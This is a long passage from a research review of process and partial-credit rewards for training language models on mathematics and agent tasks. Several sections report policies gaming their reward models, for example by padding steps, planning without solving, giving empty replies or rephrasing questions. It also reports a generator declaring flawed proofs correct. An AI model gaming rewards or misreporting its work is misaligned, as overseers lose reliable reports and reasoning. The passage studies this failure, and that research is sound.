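
Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without any labels, not even final answers. They assume that a certain step in a solution is the first error, put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after that one, and measure the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to these signs. They score several solutions together, which makes the judgments more reliable, and then train the PRM to predict the error positions with high scores. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the PRM reached an F1 score (here an average of the accuracies on flawed and on correct solutions) of 58 on grade-school problems and 40 on the hardest set. The same language model reached 50 and 27 when it scored each solution separately.

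### Selecting among finished answers

The easiest use of a step scorer is *best-of-N selection*, in which a policy generates $N$ complete answers and the scorer picks one. The policy doesn't change.

Uesato and colleagues compared scorers on grade-school problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate written solutions. A majority vote among 96 answers was wrong on 22.3% of problems. Selecting answers with a scorer trained on final answers cut this to 14.8%, and using one trained on step labels cut it to 14.1%. The researchers also measured reasoning error, the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step. It fell from 11.4% with majority voting to 4.4% with the final-answer scorer and 3.5% with the step-label scorer. These figures come from 200 solutions per method, and annotators disagreed so often that the difference between the two scorers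 is not meaningful.

Although the scorer was trained only on final answers, its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to correct answers.

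Lightman and colleagues used more data and harder problems, and found a clearer advantage for step labels. Their process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct, multiplies these probabilities to score a solution, and selects the solution with the highest score. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

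Because the two scorers in that comparison had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM labeled the same solutions in different ways. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. A small number of step labels led to performance similar to that from a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference.

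Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search that keeps the most promising partial solutions after each step. The search was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N selection with an outcome scorer, and it matched that method's accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less compute. Part of this gain comes from searching step by step. When they used the progress scorer only to pick among finished answers, the gain for a 9-billion-parameter model was about 4%.

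The source of the labels may matter less than their cost suggests. Gadetsky and colleagues compared how accurately ten scorers selected from eight answers, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Some scorers were based on human labels, sampled continuations or implicit rewards, and others used no labels. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. Extra information about reliability did help Li and colleagues, who penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. On problems that combine text and images, this raised the accuracy of selection from 16 answers by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model behind the PRM.

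### Training on the scores

A scorer that selects answers well may still work badly as a training reward. When used for selection, it scores only answers that a fixed policy writes. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, including text that the scorer overrates and that the original policy would almost never have written.

Gadetsky and colleagues found that their label-free PRM and a PRM trained on human labels were equally good at selection, at 60.1% and 60.0%. When the label-free PRM was the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training ran to the end without collapsing and gave slightly better results than a reward for correct final answers. Training with the other PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations because the policy learned to exploit it. A general-purpose model of the same size eventually exploited both PRMs. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong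 and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures mainly to adding up step scores.

In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, training on step scores brought only a small gain. With the step-trained scorer, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one, and was then trained to imitate the resulting solutions. With the answer-trained scorer, it was trained to imitate the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. The table gives the share of wrong final answers.

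| Training after imitation of written solutions | One answer per problem | Selection from 96 answers with a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| On solutions with correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| On solutions that the answer-trained scorer preferred | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| On steps that the step-trained scorer preferred | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Without selection, training on step scores was barely better than training on correct answers and worse than training on scores from the answer-trained scorer. The step-trained scorer was at a disadvantage because Uesato and colleagues had human labels for only 1,560 solutions.

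Setlur and colleagues got much better results from progress. They trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, and adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7%. The 2-billion-parameter model also needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model worked best as the prover for both policies, even though each policy soon overtook it. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the probability of success under a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after the question is rephrased, so each rephrasing got a high score.

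### Rewarding the correct beginning

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first error. Of 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct beginning made up 34% of the attempt on average.

These beginnings seemed to be useful. For 8 of the 30 problems in a 2025 competition, the model failed in all 32 attempts, but at least one of 32 continuations from some correct beginning succeeded. But the comparison favors the beginnings, because 32 continuations from each of 32 failed attempts give the model up to 1,024 more tries. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would have a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 fresh tries.

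Their method gives every token of a correct attempt a value of 1, every token of a correct beginning a value $\alpha$ of 0.5, and all other tokens 0. It then subtracts the average value for the group. In the olympiad example, with steps of equal length, the attempts average 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, so the group average is 0.375:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.625 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
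| B | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| C | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| D | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

C's correct first step now gets a positive advantage. Under the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, it got −1 because the later steps failed. The method also works when every attempt in the group fails, as long as the attempts don't all go wrong at once.

Liu and colleagues tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the average accuracy.

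| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Binary mixed with the average PRM score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt, based on the share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Reward for the correct beginning only | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The third and fourth rows both use the position of the first error, but only the fourth directs the reward to the correct steps. The comparison supports the second premise of the argument for finer signals, that they should reach individual steps, more directly than it supports partial credit in general. However, the gain over the binary reward is under two points and depends on details of the method. Liu and colleagues had to leave the end of each correct beginning unrewarded because the policy otherwise learned to cut its reasoning into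 many tiny steps.

### Pivotal decisions in agents

An AI agent works in turns, taking an action and then observing the result. A turn is a natural unit for step rewards, and researchers can often restore the environment to an earlier state to see what would have happened after a different action.

One such test removes an action and replays the rest. In *TrajEvolve* (2026), an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, has to put a clean knife on a side table. It searches two drawers before it finds the knife. Replays succeed without the first four actions, so those actions get no credit. This measures whether an action was necessary in hindsight, which is different from whether it made progress. The agent didn't know where the knife was, and ruling out two drawers may have raised its chance of finding it. The test also works only for successful attempts.

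Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measure progress directly, but only where it is likely to matter. Their method, ProVer, has three stages:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference.
2. The policy writes eight continuations from the state before these turns and eight from the state after them. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated progress, $\hat\Delta$.
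3. If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, the method adds it to the GRPO advantage of those turns.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If the success rate rises from 2 in 8 to 7 in 8 across the proposed turns, the advantage of those turns becomes 1.375, and the attempt's other turns keep 0.75.

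ProVer raised the average score on ALFWorld, an online shopping task and a search task from 54.1% to 59.4% for a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving GRPO the same number of extra rollouts didn't help. Using a language model's scores directly, without continuations to check them, gave averages of 54.3% and 62.3%. Choosing the turns well also mattered. On the search task, 62.5% of the turns the language model proposed showed positive progress, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen turns.

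An estimate from eight continuations is noisy, and the method ignores negative estimates. If the policy succeeds half the time both before and after some useless turns, those turns still get a positive estimate 40% of the time, and an average bonus of about 0.10. ProVer also needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help when every attempt fails.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, address that case by asking a commercial model whether each step made progress toward completing the task. The model answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, standardizes these probabilities within each group and adds them to the advantage. Each probability is a judgment about whether the step helped, not a measurement of how much progress it made. A probability of 0.9 means only that the step very likely helped.

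The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% with GRPO to 90.0%, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms not used in training. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. In the first iteration, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop, so GRPO had little training signal. The scoring model receives the outcome of each attempt, but it gave an action without effect the same score in successful and failed attempts, which suggests that the scores don't merely repeat the outcome.

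The choice of baseline was critical. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product on WebShop, so its purchases scored low and its searches scored high. With the group average as the baseline for every step, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, even though it can succeed only by buying. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each action only with actions of the same kind, such as one purchase with another.

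Fan and colleagues tried replacing the scoring model with a simple rule that gave credit to every valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. After 60 iterations, the validation success rate was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 71.1% for DM-PRM, each in a single run. The agent had learned to look around and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

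### DeepSeek-R1's objections

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from January 2025, tried PRMs and dropped them. They found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
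- A trained PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

Agents largely avoid the first problem because their work already divides into turns, but it remains in written reasoning. Liu and colleagues had the policy number its own steps, which let it gain reward by splitting them.

On the second objection, later work has done more to make labels cheaper than to make them more accurate. The PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues needs no labels, but it scores 40 on the hardest problems in ProcessBench and so misses many first errors. Jung and colleagues measure success rates instead of judging correctness. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify individual steps exactly.

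Later methods limit reward hacking mostly by relying less on the PRM's scores. Liu and colleagues use only the position of the first error, and Jung and colleagues use a language model only to decide where to measure. *VeriGate* likewise treats the main problem as adding step scores without losing the reliability of verified outcomes. Experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues show that hacking remains common but is not inevitable.

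The extra computation is now modest in some cases. Liu and colleagues' PRM lengthens each training step by about 10%, and scoring takes less than 2% of the training time in Fan and colleagues' experiments. ProVer lengthens each training step by 10% on ALFWorld but by 62% on the search task. However, the policies trained in all these experiments, including those of Setlur and colleagues, had at most 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and its developers' objection was about training at that scale.

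## When partial credit changes what is being optimized

Partial credit can steer a policy away from complete solutions even when every score is correct, because it changes which behavior earns the highest average reward. This differs from most reward hacking, which exploits a scorer's mistakes.

### Stopping at 5 points

Suppose a policy working on the olympiad problem has proved the inequality and boundedness, which gives it 5 of the 7 points. It can stop there or try to prove periodicity, which in this example means replacing the boundedness argument with a more ambitious one that would give both results. The proof scores 7 if the new argument works, but only 1 if it fails, because only the inequality is left.

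If trying succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $7q + (1-q) = 1 + 6q$ points on average, which is more than the 5 points for stopping only if $q > 2/3$. Under a binary reward, stopping earns 0 and trying earns $q$ on average, so trying is better whenever $q > 0$.

The difference comes from the risk of losing points. If a failed try left the 5 points intact, partial credit would favor trying too. Which reward is right depends on the goal. A developer who values partial proofs in proportion to their marks should want the policy to stop when $q$ is one half, and a developer who wants complete proofs should not. (The calculation also takes the marks as accurate, although graders of proofs sometimes invent errors.)

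The effect can sustain itself. Early in training $q$ might be 0.3, so trying earns 2.8 points on average and stopping earns 5. Training then makes trying rarer, so the policy gets little practice at the last step and $q$ may never reach 2/3.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a marking scheme meant to avoid this trap. A second model checked each finished attempt at a single competition problem for five milestones. The researchers rejected equal credit, such as 0.15 per milestone, because a policy might complete three milestones and stop. They chose rising weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer. If a failed try for the answer earned nothing, a policy with three milestones would need a 45% chance of success to make trying worthwhile under the equal weights, but only 20% under the rising ones. Squaring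 the olympiad marks similarly lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

The scheme also deducted 0.3 from attempts that looped without reaching the answer, because policies often repeat early steps to collect credit. The researchers didn't test equal weights, so the paper gives a reason to expect early stopping but doesn't measure it.

With the rising weights, the model that had stalled near 10% under a binary reward solved the problem 92.2% of the time. That is a large gain, but on one problem with a marking scheme written specially for it. A version of the model first trained to avoid the correct answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never solved the problem. The scheme gives exactly 0.6 for reaching all five milestones without the right answer, and also for a known near miss, 118 instead of 117. This model may have been unable to go further because its earlier training had suppressed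 the answer.

A simpler task in the same paper shows the distortion more directly. Models had to reproduce a movie quote, and the graded reward measured how close the spelling was. The graded reward helped a model that rarely produced the quote. But a model that already produced it fairly often made fewer exact copies than under the binary reward, probably because a near copy received almost as much reward as a perfect one.

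### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem long before they trained language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a soccer robot rewarded for reaching the ball can collect that reward repeatedly without scoring.

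The slides by Klassen explain a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved about such extra rewards. Let the *potential* $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives a number to each state $s$, here the problem plus everything written so far. The theorem concerns an extra reward for each step of the form

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

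where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Adding this reward never changes which policies are best.

With $\gamma = 1$, the proof takes one line. Over an attempt of $n$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state $s_0$ is the bare problem, so it is the same for every attempt. If the potential of every finished attempt is 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the policy wrote. The average total of every policy then shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$.

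The condition on finished attempts is easy to overlook, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include it in their definition of a potential. In the olympiad example, let the potential be the marks earned so far, and let a complete proof earn a final reward of 7 and any other attempt 0. Finishing the attempt resets the potential to 0, so the policy has to pay its marks back:

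| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Finishing | Sum of extra rewards | Total with final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | +1 | +4 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit gives the same step rewards but never subtracts them later. When they are subtracted for an incomplete proof, a policy that has 5 points and stops loses 5. If it tries for the full proof instead, its average further reward is $7q - 5$, which is higher than $-5$ for any $q$ above 0. The binary reward also favors trying.

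Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the task, any other change besides rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task. Other bonuses may still do no harm, but nothing rules it out in advance.

The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues are also potential differences, with the probability of success as the potential. They sum to the outcome reward minus a constant, so adding them to the outcome reward counts the outcome twice, which doesn't change the best policy either.

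### Where a constant total can still help

A drawback of this guarantee is that the extra rewards may have no effect in GRPO with outcome rewards. If they add the same constant to the total reward of every attempt at a problem, subtracting the group average removes that constant, and the update is the same as it would be without them.

A method that credits each step with its own reward and all later ones gains little more. The extra rewards from step $t$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s_{t-1})$. This sum depends only on what the policy wrote before step $t$, so it acts merely as a baseline.

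Potential differences can help much more when a method learns from a step's reward without waiting for the end. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential equaled the best future reward obtainable from each state. With the potential differences added, every state's best future reward would be 0, and a step's immediate reward would show how good the step was. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding these rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates of future reward. GRPO has no such estimates to initialize.

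Potential differences also can't replace the check on the outcome. If they are the only reward, every policy earns the same total, so all are optimal, as MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) points out. The handout adds that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Sums, products, averages and minimums

Scores for correctness are not potential differences, so a policy can earn a high score for one correct step after another without getting closer to a solution, and without losing any of that score later. The rule for combining the scores then determines what the policy learns to do.

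The table compares a sound attempt with a flawed one, using hypothetical scores between 0 and 1. In the last column, the flawed attempt also contains three easy steps, such as restating the problem, that score 0.99 each.

| Rule | Sound: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Flawed: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Flawed, with three easy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
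| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding over correctness. Averaging them means more padding is needed, but eight easy steps would still lift the flawed attempt above the sound one. Padding doesn't raise the product or the minimum, but the product penalizes long solutions, since fifty steps that score 0.98 each come to 0.36. Both rules can also encourage a policy to merge its work into fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for a low score.

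The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums the step scores after normalizing them across the group, but this doesn't prevent padding. Suppose attempt B, which fails on periodicity, restates the problem three times before its failed step, and the PRM scores each restatement as correct. B's first step then gets an advantage of +2.86, compared with +2.45 for the first step of the complete proof.

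Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the other four rules in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and gave it one combined score at the end of each solution. On grade-school problems, the maximum worked best, raising accuracy by a third relative to the starting model. On the harder MATH problems, all four rules lowered accuracy, while a scorer trained on whole solutions raised it by about 18%. The average and the minimum did badly on both sets.

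It is odd that the maximum did best, because a solution full of mistakes can still score well under it if one step looks good. But the policy was very weak. When Pan and colleagues trained it on only one of the two sets, it solved at most 2.6% of the problems in either. Batch sizes and learning rates also differed between the rules, so this experiment mainly shows that the choice of rule matters.

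### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues got much better results from the minimum step score with a method called PURE. They trained a PRM on human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, and used it to train three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When they added up the step scores instead, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

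In one of their training examples, the attempt began with three planning steps, followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM scored the planning highly, so the sum made planning more probable and the wrong solution steps less probable, and the policy learned to plan without ever solving anything.

PURE replaces the sum with the lowest score still to come. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst step, step $t$ gets

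$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives low scores most of the weight. If B's steps score +1, +1 and −1, summing from each step onward credits them with +1, 0 and −1, while the minimum gives all three −1, penalizing the sound steps as much as the failed one. The minimum is more stable partly because it gives up step-level credit, and it comes close to an outcome reward that needs no answer key.

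With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The PRM alone brought the mathematics model to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a reward based on final answers, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Around step 270, the policy began to earn high rewards with replies such as "Thank you" or with empty replies, because the PRM scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow. Similar hacking occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

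Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the mixed reward's lead over the answer-based reward comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%. The mixed reward also led on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with gains spread across most of the benchmarks.

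Training can still fail when the answers are known. In another run with the mixed reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Training collapsed within five updates once long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check.

### Mixing step scores with the outcome

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the mixture directly while training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Their "process reward" is the share of an attempt's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution. GRPO receives it as one number per attempt, so it is really partial credit. They also penalized attempts with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

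The table gives accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 problems. The last two columns, based on 45 problems, give the share of attempts with valid reasoning and the average deviation from the reference number of steps.

| Weight on steps / answer | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Deviation in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
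| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Partial credit alone gave the most correct answers, ten points more than the answer-based reward. It also gave the longest and least valid reasoning, despite the penalty on length. These measurements contradict the abstract, which describes the solutions as more valid and closer to the reference length. Even the share of steps that matched the reference fell, from 79% in the untrained model to 64%. Giving the answer a weight of 0.1 restored most of the quality and lowered accuracy by less than three points. There were only 45 problems, so the difference between 22% and 40% could be due to chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is too large for that.

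Rewarding visible reasoning trains a policy to write whatever scores well, so the text can become a less reliable record for people who oversee the model by reading it. Cheng and colleagues observed empty planning in 2025, and Palandye and colleagues found invalid solutions in 2026. In both cases, the reasoning had shifted toward what the reward favored.

A weighted mixture still rewards a wrong attempt if its steps score well. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove that reward with a method called PROGRS. It combines an attempt's step scores into one number and adds this as a bonus to the binary advantage. For wrong attempts, it first subtracts the average score of all the wrong attempts in the group. Their bonuses then average 0, so the scores can rank wrong attempts without rewarding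 them overall.

In one case, the policy had to maximize an expression in four variables and wrongly set all four equal. The solution was tidy and scored 0.736, but the wrong attempts in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093.

With marks divided by 7 and a bonus weight of 1, the method gives the olympiad attempts advantages of +2.73 for A, −0.15 for B, −0.72 for C and −0.86 for D. The update still makes B less probable, but B's penalty is much smaller than D's. If these advantages stay fixed, a policy holding 5 points should try for the full proof when its chance of success exceeds about 17%, compared with 67% under plain partial credit.

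Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over ten runs. The comparison uses the GRPO variant DAPO with a binary reward. All three methods in the table sampled eight attempts per problem.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 68.4% | 48.8% | 12.3% |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 67.8% | 54.0% | 8.3% |
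| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 10.7% |

On MATH-500, the step scores helped only when combined with the subtraction. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every attempt. But they subtracted it only from wrong attempts, which widens the gap between right and wrong, much as a larger reward for the correct answer would. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With four attempts per problem, subtracting one average from all attempts gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while subtracting it only from the wrong ones gave 74.1%.

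The advantage was less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for a binary baseline, but only 57.0% on AMC 2023, where the same baseline scored 66.0%.

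## Graded rewards for mathematical proofs

The case for partial credit is strongest in mathematical proofs. A problem that begins "prove that" already states its conclusion, so a program has no final answer to compare with a known one. Some proof problems also ask for an answer, but Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, note that the reasoning behind a correct answer may still contain substantial errors.

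A long argument can also be sound except for one gap. In the olympiad problem behind attempts A to D, each term of a sequence is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number $c$, and the task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. A number $m$ has at most $m/2 + 1$ divisors, so a very large term is followed by one little more than half its size, and the sequence stays bounded. A bounded sequence of whole numbers must take some value twice. Each term determines the next, so the sequence repeats from then on. A solver who proves boundedness but omits the last part has most of the proof and still gets 0 under a binary reward.

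Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every proof the model writes during training, so developers use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes make the reward inaccurate.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the problem of invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a very large model both to write proofs and to grade them. They collected 17,503 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample on three levels:

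- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

This scale is coarser than marks out of 7. Attempt A would score 1, while C and D would score 0. B's score would depend on whether its failure on periodicity counts as a minor error or a critical gap.

Shao and colleagues then trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and predicts a score $s'$. If the experts' score was $s$ and the output had the right format, the verifier's reward was

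$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The formula gives partial credit to the grader itself. A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a perfect proof gets half the reward, and one that predicts 0 gets nothing. (A verifier that always predicted 0.5 without reading the proof would never get less than half.)

But this reward depends only on the score, not on the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a detail in its last step. A verifier that misses the omission, reports a nonexistent mistake in the first step and predicts 0.5 still gets the full reward. Training therefore doesn't penalize the verifier for inventing faults in flawed proofs if the score is right.

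To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the predicted score. They multiplied its score $m$ into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot m$$

An analysis that gives the right score but invents a fault now earns little or no reward. On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier was also used to reward the analyses during training, part of the rise may reflect a closer fit to its scoring rather than better analyses.

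The next stage trained a *generator* to write proofs, with GRPO and the verifier's score as the reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore required it to follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m\big)$$

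Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If every accurate self-assessment gets $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on $m$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

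A policy that admits its proof has failed receives a reward of 0.24, about a quarter of the reward for a complete proof. An accurate self-assessment adds the same 0.24 whatever the proof is worth, so it doesn't change when the policy should take risks. Replacing a proof worth 0.5 with a more ambitious one that scores either 1 or 0 raises the expected reward if the new proof succeeds more than half the time. The policy can often avoid that gamble, because it reasons at length before writing its final response and can keep the earlier proof if the new one fails.

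As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training labels. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, that score became the label. A proof was labeled 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault, and unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely.

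The finished model reached gold-medal level at two olympiads. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Experts graded these proofs.

For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then repeatedly rewrote the best proofs in response to the analyses, for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore reflect extensive search as well as training. Both depend on the verifier, which supplies the reward in training and guides the search afterwards.

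### QED-Nano and marks out of seven

Qu and colleagues applied graded rewards to QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO on olympiad problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems.

Besides checkpoints, each scheme lists claims that earn no credit and mistakes that lose points. In the sequence problem, a solver gets no credit for arguing that the sequence is bounded merely because a number's divisor count is smaller than the number itself. That argument fails because adding $c$ at each step could still make the terms grow. A proof of boundedness that never explains why some value must repeat gets at most 5 points. A solver loses one point for using a divisor-count bound that fails for small numbers.

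Rules that give no credit for certain statements matter more in training than in an ordinary exam, because a policy that makes thousands of attempts can discover which plausible statements earn points. The rules remove the reward for some of those statements in advance. One grading scheme for a geometry problem allows two routes to a full score but gives at most 3 points to a solver who assumes the central fact without proving it.

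Qu and colleagues also tested which model should apply the schemes. They subtracted the average mark for each problem from the mark of each proof, and compared the results with a reference grader's marks, adjusted the same way. They chose this measure because GRPO also subtracts the group average, so a grader that gives every proof one point too many does no harm.

On 438 proofs, grades from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B differed from human grades by an average of 1.21 points with a strict prompt and 1.43 with a more flexible one. The strict prompt penalizes a proof for omitting a step in the marking scheme, even if the proof takes a different approach, so training with it may make a policy less likely to find unusual proofs.

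The grader's error, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's marks, was 1.19 points on proofs typical of the training data. A 120-billion-parameter version reduced it only to 1.16, so Qu and colleagues used the smaller, faster model. This error is larger than the difference between C and D, and more than half the difference between A and B. Using many rollouts partly cancels random errors but not consistent ones.

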